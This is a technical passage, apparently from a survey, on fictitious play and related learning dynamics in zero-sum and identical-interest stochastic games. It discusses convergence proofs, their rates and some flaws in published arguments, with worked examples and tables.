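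This game has only one payoff, so the requirement on initial guesses would force u to start at the right value. But the same thing happens in larger games. If every continuation payoff rises by the same amount c, all auxiliary payoffs rise by δc and no best response changes. The strategies therefore follow the same path, while the extra amount shrinks as ct^(−(1−δ)).

Suppose the players in the example with states M and R start at their equilibrium strategies, but with guesses of 3 and 2 instead of the correct 2 and 1. Both guesses are within the payoff range of 0 to 7. The strategies can stay constant, and both guesses are then too high by exactly 1/√t at time t. At t = 100 the error is 0.1, whereas a rate of 1/t would give 0.01.

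More generally, if two sets of initial guesses differ by c in every state of any game, they still differ by ct^(−(1−δ)) at time t, so at least one of them is off by at least half that amount. Because the gaps are of order 1/t, step 3 of the proof implies that the error is at most a constant times t^(−(1−δ)). The correct general rate is therefore t^(−(1−δ)).

The last step of the paper's proof is wrong. The final inequality shows that the distance g between u and the current auxiliary values satisfies dg/dt ≤ −κg/t, with κ = 2(1 − δ)/(5 − δ). This guarantees only a rate of t^(−κ), which is slower than 1/t because κ is never above 0.4.

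| Discount factor | Power of t in the paper's last inequality | Actual power of t | Extra time for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 100 times as long |
| 0.8 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 100,000 times as long |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.1 | 10 billion times as long |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 10¹⁰⁰ times as long |

The error in the article by Leslie and colleagues does not affect the convergence theorem, since the continuation payoffs and strategies still converge. No correction to the article seems to exist. In *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, Baudin and Laraki (2021) prove the theorem again for a wider family of update speeds but do not state a 1/t rate.

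The wider family includes rules in which the continuation payoffs u move at speed k/t instead of 1/t. A uniform error then falls as t^(−k(1−δ)), while the duality gaps remain of order 1/t, so any k above 1/(1 − δ) restores the 1/t rate. For δ = 0.9, any k above 10 is enough.

The slow rate matters even more if the players respond to the frequencies of past choices, because t is then the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in one-shot games. With δ = 1/2, a tenfold improvement multiplies t by 100 and so raises the number of rounds to the hundredth power.

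### Learning only in the current state

In the dynamics described so far, the players adjust their strategies in every state at every moment. Leslie and colleagues also analyse a version in which the game is in one state at a time and stays there for a random period. Each player best-responds, in the current state's auxiliary game, to a belief about the opponent's mixed strategy there, and then moves that belief towards the action the opponent takes. Beliefs about play in other states stay unchanged, but the continuation payoffs of all states keep changing at rate 1/t.

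This version requires that the game can move from any state to any other in one step, whatever the players do. Otherwise players might never correct wrong beliefs. Suppose the players had choices in R, and player 1 began with the false belief that player 2 plays very well there. Player 1 might avoid (B,B), and if the game never reached R, the belief would never change. In the example as given, the missing transitions do no harm because the players have no choices in R and so nothing to learn there.

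The proof divides time into long windows. With high probability, the game spends enough time in every state during each window, however the players behave. A state's duality gap shrinks while the game is in that state. At other times, the gap can grow only through changes in the continuation payoffs, and these changes become negligible.

For any tolerance μ and any late enough time t, beliefs and continuation payoffs stay within μ of their targets from time μt to time t with probability above 1 − μ. With μ = 0.01, for example, they stay within 0.01 of their targets during the last 99% of the time up to t, with probability above 99%. This guarantee is weaker than convergence with probability one, because rare departures remain possible at later dates.

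### Very patient players and long-run averages

In some applications, players value the future almost as much as the present. As δ rises to 1, the value of each state tends to a limit. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that this limit is also the value of the game in which players care only about their long-run average payoff. In the example, the values of both states tend to about 1.89. The value of M drops below 2 because the free round in R, which helps player 2, counts for more when players are patient.

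Leslie and colleagues let δ rise during play to reach this limit. From t = 2, the discount factor follows

dδ/dt = (1 − δ)/(t log t),

so 1 − δ equals a constant C divided by log t. The strategies and continuation payoffs move as before. There are now three speeds, with strategies fastest and the discount factor slowest. The proof needs δ to move so slowly that u can keep up with the changing values, although Shapley's contraction gets weaker as δ approaches 1.

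However, convergence is extremely slow. A uniform error in the continuation payoffs falls as (log t)^(−C), by the same calculation as for a fixed δ. If δ starts at 1/2, C is about 0.35, and halving the error requires raising t to the power 7.4. Simple adaptation can find the limit in principle, but it isn't a practical way to compute it.

Fictitious play can fail if players look at long-run averages from the start. Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007), in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*, constructed a game with two players, two states and two actions per player in each state, where fictitious play need not converge even though there is only one stationary equilibrium. The game is irreducible, so play can always get from one state to the other, and only one player's actions affect the transitions. The failure therefore does not come from unreachable states or complicated transitions.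 In one-shot games with two players and two actions each, fictitious play converges unless there are ties.

Their version of fictitious play is for two-player games in general, not just zero-sum ones. Leslie and colleagues leave open whether a two-speed dynamic like theirs would converge under long-run average payoffs. Their proof does not cover this case because nothing shrinks the error in the continuation payoffs when δ equals 1.

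### Players with private estimates

A shared u simplifies the proof and keeps every auxiliary game zero-sum, but two opponents are unlikely to agree on the value of each state. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) let each player keep private estimates of these values and prove that play still converges.

Each player has two things for every state. One is a belief about the opponent's mixture, based on the actions the opponent has taken there. The other is a table Q with the estimated discounted payoff for every pair of actions. A round goes as follows:

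1. Both players see the current state and pick a best response to their beliefs, with their own tables as payoffs. They may break ties in any way.
2. Each player sees the opponent's action and moves the belief for this state towards it, by a fraction a of the distance.
3. Each player moves the table entries for this state, by a smaller fraction b, towards the current payoff plus δ times the expected worth of the next state. The worth of a state is the highest payoff the player expects there, given the beliefs and the table.

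The fractions a and b shrink as the number of visits to the state grows, and the ratio b/a tends to zero, so the tables change more slowly than the beliefs. Each fraction must sum to infinity over time, and the game must visit every state infinitely often. The players don't need to know that the game is zero-sum.

The difficulty comes from the third step, in which each player expects to do as well as a best response would. If both players in matching pennies initially believe that the other always shows heads, each expects to win 1. Their expectations add up to 2, although the true payoffs add up to 0. Whenever the players' tables add up to zero, the sum of their expectations equals the duality gap. This excess carries over into the next tables, so the auxiliary games are generally not zero-sum, and the one-shot proof does not apply to them directly.

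Sayin and colleagues solve this by bounding the optimism. Let h be the sum of the two players' expectations in a state, and let D be the largest absolute value of any entry in the sum of their tables. As in the analysis of Shapley's game, h falls at the rate h − S while the tables stay fixed, where S is the players' combined payoff at their current best responses. Since S is at most D, h eventually falls to at most D plus a vanishing error.

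The true payoffs cancel when the two tables are added, so the sum of the tables moves towards at most δ times the largest h, which is at most about δD. D therefore shrinks to zero, and the auxiliary games become zero-sum in the limit. The players' expectations then approach the values of these games, and the tables converge to their equilibrium values because Shapley's operator is a contraction. The beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium with probability one.

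The method still works approximately when the players' payoffs are only roughly opposed. If the two payoffs in a round sum to at most d in absolute value, each table ends up within d(1 + δ)/(δ(1 − δ)²) of its target, which is about 56d when δ = 0.8. Sayin and colleagues do not multiply totals by 1 − δ, so when δ = 0.8 a total can be five times the largest payoff in a round. If d is 1% of that payoff, the bound is about 11% of the largest possible total.

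A uniform error in one player's private table can also decay slowly. In a simulation with three states, four actions and δ = 0.8, Sayin and colleagues used b = 1/(n + 1) at the nth visit to a state. If the game visits all states equally often, the error then falls roughly as n^(−0.2), so about a tenth of it remains after 100,000 visits to each state. Their theorem also allows b = (n + 1)^(−0.8) together with their choice of a = (n + 1)^(−0.51), which would leave only about 0.01% of the error after the same number of visits.

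### Players who do not know the rules

The same article covers players who know neither their own payoff tables nor the transition probabilities. They observe the state, the opponent's action and the payoff they receive. After each round, a player updates only the table entry for the pair of actions that occurred, using the state that came next in place of the expectation over all next states. This is a form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for estimating the long-run payoff of actions by trial and error. Each player picks an action at random with a small probability ε in order to try out every pair of actions.

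Play then ends up near an equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues prove that neither player could eventually gain more than

2ε(1 + δ)²R / (δ(1 − δ)⁴)

by switching to another strategy, where R is the sum of the two players' largest payoffs in a round. The bound is very loose. For δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, the settings in their simulation, it is about 200 times the largest payoff, whereas no switch could gain more than ten times that payoff. To rule out anything, ε would have to be below about 0.001. In the simulation itself, the estimates approached the true values, but more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the rules.

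*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) also removes the need to see the opponent's actions. ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game.) Each player estimates only how well their own actions do in each state and does not need to know that the players' interests are opposed. The estimates for actions again change faster than the estimates for states.

Players who learn from their own payoffs usually follow a smoothed best response, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability. They therefore keep learning about every action, but play settles away from the equilibrium. In the opposed-payoff game from the first section, both players pick B a third of the time in equilibrium. If they instead choose each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/0.1), player 1 picks B about 36% of the time and player 2 about 31%, and the duality gap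 is about 0.045. Less smoothing reduces this bias, but players then rarely try some actions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave the first bounds for this kind of learning that hold after a finite number of rounds and apply to the players' current strategies rather than an average over time. In their method, players use smoothed best responses in the auxiliary games and update the continuation payoffs as in Shapley's method. A player who uses this method against an opponent whose strategy converges also learns a best response to that strategy.

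In one-shot games, Chen and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/K after K rounds, apart from the smoothing bias. In a broader class of smooth games, no method that uses only observed payoffs can improve on order 1/√K. Zero-sum games with finitely many choices allow the faster rate because payoffs are linear in each player's mixed strategy. Larger steps remove the initial error faster but leave more noise.

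Work since 2024 has extended these bounds. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) points out that bounds on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned from the best fixed choice in hindsight, generally give no guarantee about the players' current strategies. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) covers one-shot games in which several players each play a separate game against each neighbour and all payoffs add up to zero.

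### Players who learn at different speeds or see different things

Most of these results assume that both players use the same rule with the same step sizes, although opponents have no reason to coordinate on either. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) allows different step sizes in fictitious play and proves convergence if the discount factor δ is below the product of the ratios between the players' step sizes. With ratios of 0.8 for beliefs and 0.9 for continuation payoffs, the result requires δ below 0.72. Different speeds push the auxiliary games further from zero-sum, and a small δ limits how much of this deviation carries over into the next estimates. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) lets the players follow different learning rules, again for small discount factors.

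The players may also have different information about the state. *Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2025) studies two controllers who push the same system in opposite directions, each with only noisy measurements of it. They take turns computing exact best responses. Each must then estimate both the state and the other's estimate of it, so the number of quantities to track grows with every turn. But in numerical experiments, the value of the game settled after a few turns, because the higher layers of estimates made almost no difference to the outcome.

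## Identical-interest stochastic games

In a one-shot game where all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play converges in every such game, with any number of players. Their proof does not carry over to stochastic games with a shared payoff.

The one-shot proof uses F, the shared payoff when every player mixes according to past frequencies. In round n, each player's frequencies move 1/n of the way towards a best response. F is linear in each player's mixture, so player i's move alone raises F by Δᵢ/n, where Δᵢ is what player i could gain by switching to a best response. Simultaneous moves add cross terms of order 1/n², which have a finite sum. Since F is bounded, it converges, and the terms Δᵢ/n also have a finite sum. The sum of 1/n is infinite and the gains Δᵢ change slowly, so they tend to zero.

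One example is a game with two states, L and H, and a discount factor δ of 1/2. In L, two players each pick A or B. If both pick A, each earns 1 and the game stays in L. If they differ, they earn nothing and the game stays in L. If both pick B, they earn nothing but the game moves to H, where each earns 8 without making a choice, and then returns to L. Starting from L, always picking A is worth 1 and always picking B is worth 8/3. Both are equilibria because a player who deviates alone creates a mismatch.

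If the players pick B with probabilities p and q at every visit to L, the discounted payoff from L is

U(p, q) = (2(1 − p)(1 − q) + 8pq) / (2 + pq).

This function still ranks all stationary strategies in the same way for both players. If players revised whole pure plans one at a time, the usual proof that the process stops would apply. But U is not linear in p, because p also appears in the denominator. Against a partner who always picks B, tossing a coin at each visit yields 1.6, while the average of the two pure plans' payoffs is 1.33.

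Players can avoid the curvature by best-responding in auxiliary games, as in the dynamics of Leslie and colleagues. But these games use estimates of continuation payoffs that lag behind play. When an estimate falls, auxiliary payoffs can fall even though every player is best-responding. A proof therefore has to bound how far the estimates can fall.

### The procedure

Baudin and Laraki supplied such a proof in 2022. In their procedure, players keep two records for every state s: the frequencies x(s) of each player's past actions there, and an estimate u(s) of the state's continuation payoff. In round n:

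1. **Action.** Each player picks a best response to the others' frequencies in the current state's auxiliary game. Players may break ties in any way.
2. **Beliefs.** The frequencies for the current state move towards the actions just taken, by a fraction 1/N, where N counts the visits to that state so far. Frequencies for other states stay the same.
3. **Continuation payoffs.** In every state, u(s) moves towards f(s), the auxiliary payoff at the current frequencies, by a fraction αₙ/σₙ, where σₙ = α₀ + … + αₙ.

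The third rule makes u(s) a weighted average of all past auxiliary payoffs, with weights αₙ. The weights must be positive, at most 1 and never increasing, and the fractions αₙ/σₙ must add up to infinity, which is equivalent to the weights adding up to infinity. Then αₙ/σₙ is at most 1/(n + 1), so u never moves faster than beliefs.

With αₙ = 1, u is a plain average and moves at the same speed as beliefs would in a state that play never leaves. With αₙ = 1/n, the fraction is about 1/(n log n), which corresponds to the slower updates of Leslie and colleagues. The article's main text gives 1/log n as its example of slow weights, but the fraction is then still about 1/n, so u does not move on a slower timescale than beliefs. The appendix correctly uses 1/n.

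This version describes actual play, so it requires states to recur. For some number T, play must have a positive chance of being in any given state T rounds later, wherever it starts and whatever the players do. A second version has players choose an action in every state in every round and updates all beliefs at once. It is a method of computation, and it converges without any condition on transitions.

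In identical-interest games, both versions converge with probability one to the set of stationary equilibria. Players must know the payoffs and transition probabilities and see each other's actions.

Baudin (2021), in *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical Interest Stochastic Games*, also studied a variant that updates u only in the current state. The proof covers this variant only if δ is less than one divided by the number of states (1/2 for two states). Baudin conjectured that this bound is unnecessary, and simulations with δ = 0.7 supported the conjecture.

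### Why falling estimates do no lasting harm

The argument is easiest to follow in continuous time, where u(s) moves at the rate α(t)(f(s) − u(s)). If w is the smallest value of f(s) − u(s) over all states, the estimates can fall only while w is negative.

1. Best responses can only raise f(s). Changes in u can lower it, but f(s) always changes at a rate of at least δαw, because every estimate moves at a rate of at least αw.
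2. In the state with the smallest gap, u moves at exactly αw. Hence dw/dt ≥ δαw − αw = −(1 − δ)αw.
3. A negative w therefore shrinks towards zero at least as fast as e^(−(1−δ)A), where A is the total of α so far.
4. After any date, an estimate can fall by at most |w|/(1 − δ) in total. This allowance shrinks to zero and the estimates are bounded, so they converge.
5. The auxiliary payoffs converge for the same reason. They have the same limit as the estimates, since otherwise the estimates would keep moving.
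6. Payoffs that stay bounded and fall by only a finite total can also rise by only a finite total. The players' possible gains from switching therefore have a finite total over time, and since they change at a limited speed, they tend to zero.

In the limit, no player can gain by deviating alone in any state's auxiliary game, and each state's estimate equals the payoff in that game. The strategies are therefore a stationary equilibrium.

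The allowance in step 4 cannot be made smaller. Suppose the strategies have settled and every estimate is too high by 1. Then w = −(1 − δ), so the allowance is 1, and the estimates fall by exactly 1.

When players move in rounds, simultaneous changes add errors of order 1/n², as in the one-shot proof. Baudin and Laraki show that, with equal weights, round n lowers an estimate by at most a constant times n^(−1−(1−δ)/2). The exponent is below −1, so these decreases have a finite sum.

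### Settling on the worse equilibrium

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. Suppose that in the game with states L and H, both players start with estimates of 0 and expect the other to pick A or B with equal probability. Moving to H then looks worthless, so both pick A. After the first visit, the frequencies replace the initial beliefs, so each player expects A and keeps picking A.

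Meanwhile, the estimates approach their correct values for this equilibrium, 1 for L and 4.5 for H. In the auxiliary game, (B,B) is eventually worth 2.25 and (A,A) only 1. Neither player switches to B, because B earns nothing extra against a partner who picks A.

With initial estimates of 1 and 4.5, the same fifty-fifty beliefs lead to the better equilibrium. In the first round B is worth 1.375 and A 0.75, so both players pick B and keep picking it.

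A game that Baudin generated at random, with two players, two states and two actions each, behaves similarly. In the simulation, play settled on an equilibrium worth about 0.50 from state 1 and 0.42 from state 2. If the transition tables list the chances of moving to state 1, the game also has an equilibrium worth about 0.67 and 0.54.

### Why zero-sum games need slower estimates

With identical interests, a best response by any player and an increase in any estimate both raise payoffs. Beliefs and estimates don't have to track each other accurately, so they can move at the same speed. In a zero-sum game, player 2's best responses lower player 1's payoff, so the argument about w fails.

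The zero-sum proof instead follows the duality gap of each auxiliary game, as Leslie and colleagues did. Changes in u reopen the gap at a rate of up to 4δMα, where M is a bound on payoffs and estimates, so it ends up no larger than about 4δMα/β, where β is the smallest share of time that play spends in any state. (If all states update at once, β is 1.)

If α shrinks to zero, so does this bound, and play converges to equilibrium. If α stays constant, Baudin and Laraki guarantee only an approximate equilibrium, with an error proportional to α. For payoffs between −1 and 1, δ = 0.9 and α = 1, the bound on the gap is 3.6 even if β is 1. No gap in such a game can exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative. This does not show that play with equal speeds fails to converge to equilibrium, since 3.6 is only an upper bound.

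Halving α repeatedly restores exact convergence. The players move u by a fraction α/n until a date, which they can compute in advance, when the gap is guaranteed to be below its bound for that α. They then halve α and continue, and the error bound halves each time. The published algorithm divides α by σₙ, which has to mean n here, because the halving would cancel out if σₙ also added up the halved weights.

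When the estimates update more slowly, an error common to all of them takes longer to fade. The table shows how much of that error remains after a million rounds with δ = 0.9.

| Fraction by which u moves in round n | Identical interests | Zero-sum | Share of the error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | Equilibrium | Approximate equilibrium | 25% |
| 0.1/n | Equilibrium | Approximate, with a tenth of the error bound | 87% |
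| 1/(n log n) | Equilibrium | Equilibrium (proved in continuous time) | 77% |

In general, the error falls as n^(−(1−δ)) in the top row but only as (log n)^(−(1−δ)) in the bottom row. Players with identical interests should therefore use equal weights.

### Team games and different starting estimates

The results extend to team stochastic games, where the players' payoffs differ only by a constant for each player. John Holler proved in 2020 that a stochastic game has an exact potential for the whole game only if it is a team game or the players do not influence the transitions. In the second case, each state can be treated as a separate one-shot game.

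Players in a team game may also start with different estimates. Let D be the largest difference between two players' estimates of the same state, after subtracting the constant difference in their payoffs. After the same subtraction, their auxiliary payoffs differ by at most δD, so D shrinks at a rate of at least (1 − δ)αD. D therefore tends to zero, and Baudin and Laraki prove that play still converges to the set of equilibria.

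Early disagreement can change which equilibrium the players reach. In the game with states L and H, suppose player 1 starts with estimates of 1 and 4.5, player 2 starts with 0 and 0, and both have fifty-fifty beliefs. Player 1 picks B and player 2 picks A. Each then expects the other to repeat that choice, so they swap and mismatch again. After two rounds, both have seen A and B equally often and know that H is valuable. They pick B from then on and reach the better equilibrium, which they would have missed if both had started with estimates of 0.

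The procedure of Sayin and colleagues, in which each player expects to earn as much as a best response would, is harder to analyse here because the players' estimates can differ even if they start out equal, so the auxiliary games need not keep identical interests. Baudin and Laraki left open whether it converges. Sayin and co-authors later proved convergence for identical-interest games in which a single player controls the transitions.

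### How long it can take

In 2022 Baudin and Laraki knew of no convergence rate for fictitious play with identical interests, even in one-shot games. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, then showed that it can be extremely slow. Their game with six choices per player gives both players these payoffs:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |
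|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **r2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **r3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **r4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **r5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **r6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is (r3,c4), which pays 11. From (r6,c1), sequential best-response play spirals inwards through the payoffs 1, 2, 3, ... and reaches the equilibrium after ten moves. Fictitious play follows the same spiral more slowly. While the players earn v per round, the next choice would earn v + 1, so its accumulated score catches up with the current choice's by only 1 per round. If the current choice has a score of S when they start earning v, the switch takes about S rounds, and by then the new choice has a score of about (v + 1)S.

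So each step multiplies the scores by a larger number than the previous one. With six choices, play first reaches (r3,c4) after 2.5 to 4.7 million rounds, depending on how the players break ties. It then stays there, and the frequencies start to approach the equilibrium.

With n choices, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ under any tie-breaking rule. A random starting point reduces the expected number by at most a factor of order n². This delay comes before convergence begins. In the zero-sum games of Abernethy and colleagues, the gap instead shrinks from the start as a power of t, but more slowly for larger n.

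The bound also applies to stochastic games, because a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state. In that case u adds the same amount to every payoff, so it never affects a choice. Any general guarantee for Baudin and Laraki's procedure must therefore allow the number of rounds to grow faster than exponentially with the number of choices.

Other simple rules have the same problem. In regret matching, players choose each action with a probability proportional to how much more it would have earned than their actual play. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) gives two-player identical-interest games with m actions per player in which simultaneous regret matching needs m^Ω(m) rounds to come within 1/(m + 1) of equilibrium, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to m. This holds even if both players start by choosing uniformly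 at random.

### Players who do not know the game

In *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, Baudin and Laraki (2022) dropped the assumption that players know the payoffs and transition probabilities. Each player estimates them from past averages and uses a smoothed best response. In identical-interest games, play converges to equilibria of a game whose payoffs include a small bonus for mixing. In zero-sum games, an additional error proportional to the update speed of u remains, as before. Players still have to see each other's actions, and the proof gives no convergence rate.

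Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, removed that requirement too. Each player sees only the state and their own payoff, and uses the same rule in both classes of game. For every state, the player keeps a strategy (the "actor"), an estimate q of what each of their own actions earns (the "fast critic") and an estimate v of the state's value (the "slow critic"). After round k:

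1. The estimate q for the action just taken moves towards the payoff received plus δ times v at the next state. The player divides the step by the probability of that action, so that rarely used actions learn as fast on average as common ones.
2. In every state, the strategy moves towards a mixture that puts probability 1 − ε on the action with the highest q and spreads ε evenly over all actions.
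3. In every state, v moves towards the average of q under the current strategy.

The step sizes are k^(−a) for q, k^(−b) for strategies and 1/k for v, with 1/2 < a < b < 1. Identical-interest games also require b ≥ 1.5a and a + b > 1.5. Unlike in Baudin and Laraki's procedure, q, strategies and v update at different speeds even when interests are identical. A player who cannot see the others must infer their behaviour from payoffs, and q can reflect that behaviour only if it updates faster than their strategies.

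If the game can move from any state to any other in one round, whatever the players do, then in both classes no player can eventually gain more than 2εR/(1 − δ)² by switching strategies, where R is the largest absolute value of the expected payoff in a round. With δ = 0.8, ε = 0.002 and R = 1, this bound is 0.1, while the largest possible discounted total payoff is 5.

The zero-sum proof relies on Shapley's contraction, which fails with identical interests because different equilibria can have different values. Donmez and colleagues instead show that estimated payoffs eventually fall by no more than a vanishing amount. Every strategy in the procedure gives each action at least its share of ε, and the mixture in step 2 is the best response among such strategies. Moving towards it therefore never lowers a player's estimated payoff, whereas moving towards a smoothed best response can.

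In their proof, Donmez and colleagues state that the differences between the players' estimates shrink as 1/k, but their update rule guarantees only a rate of k^(−(1−δ)), by the same calculation as for different starting estimates. The rest of the proof still works if b is larger than δ.

Their simulations, with a = 0.6, b = 0.95 and δ = 0.8, satisfy this condition. They used random games with three states and three actions per player, with two players in the zero-sum case and three in the identical-interest case. Over ten million rounds, the largest gain available to any player fell below 0.1 in both cases. The simulations updated v with step size 10/k instead of 1/k. A step size of 1/k would have left about 4% of a uniform error in v after ten million rounds.
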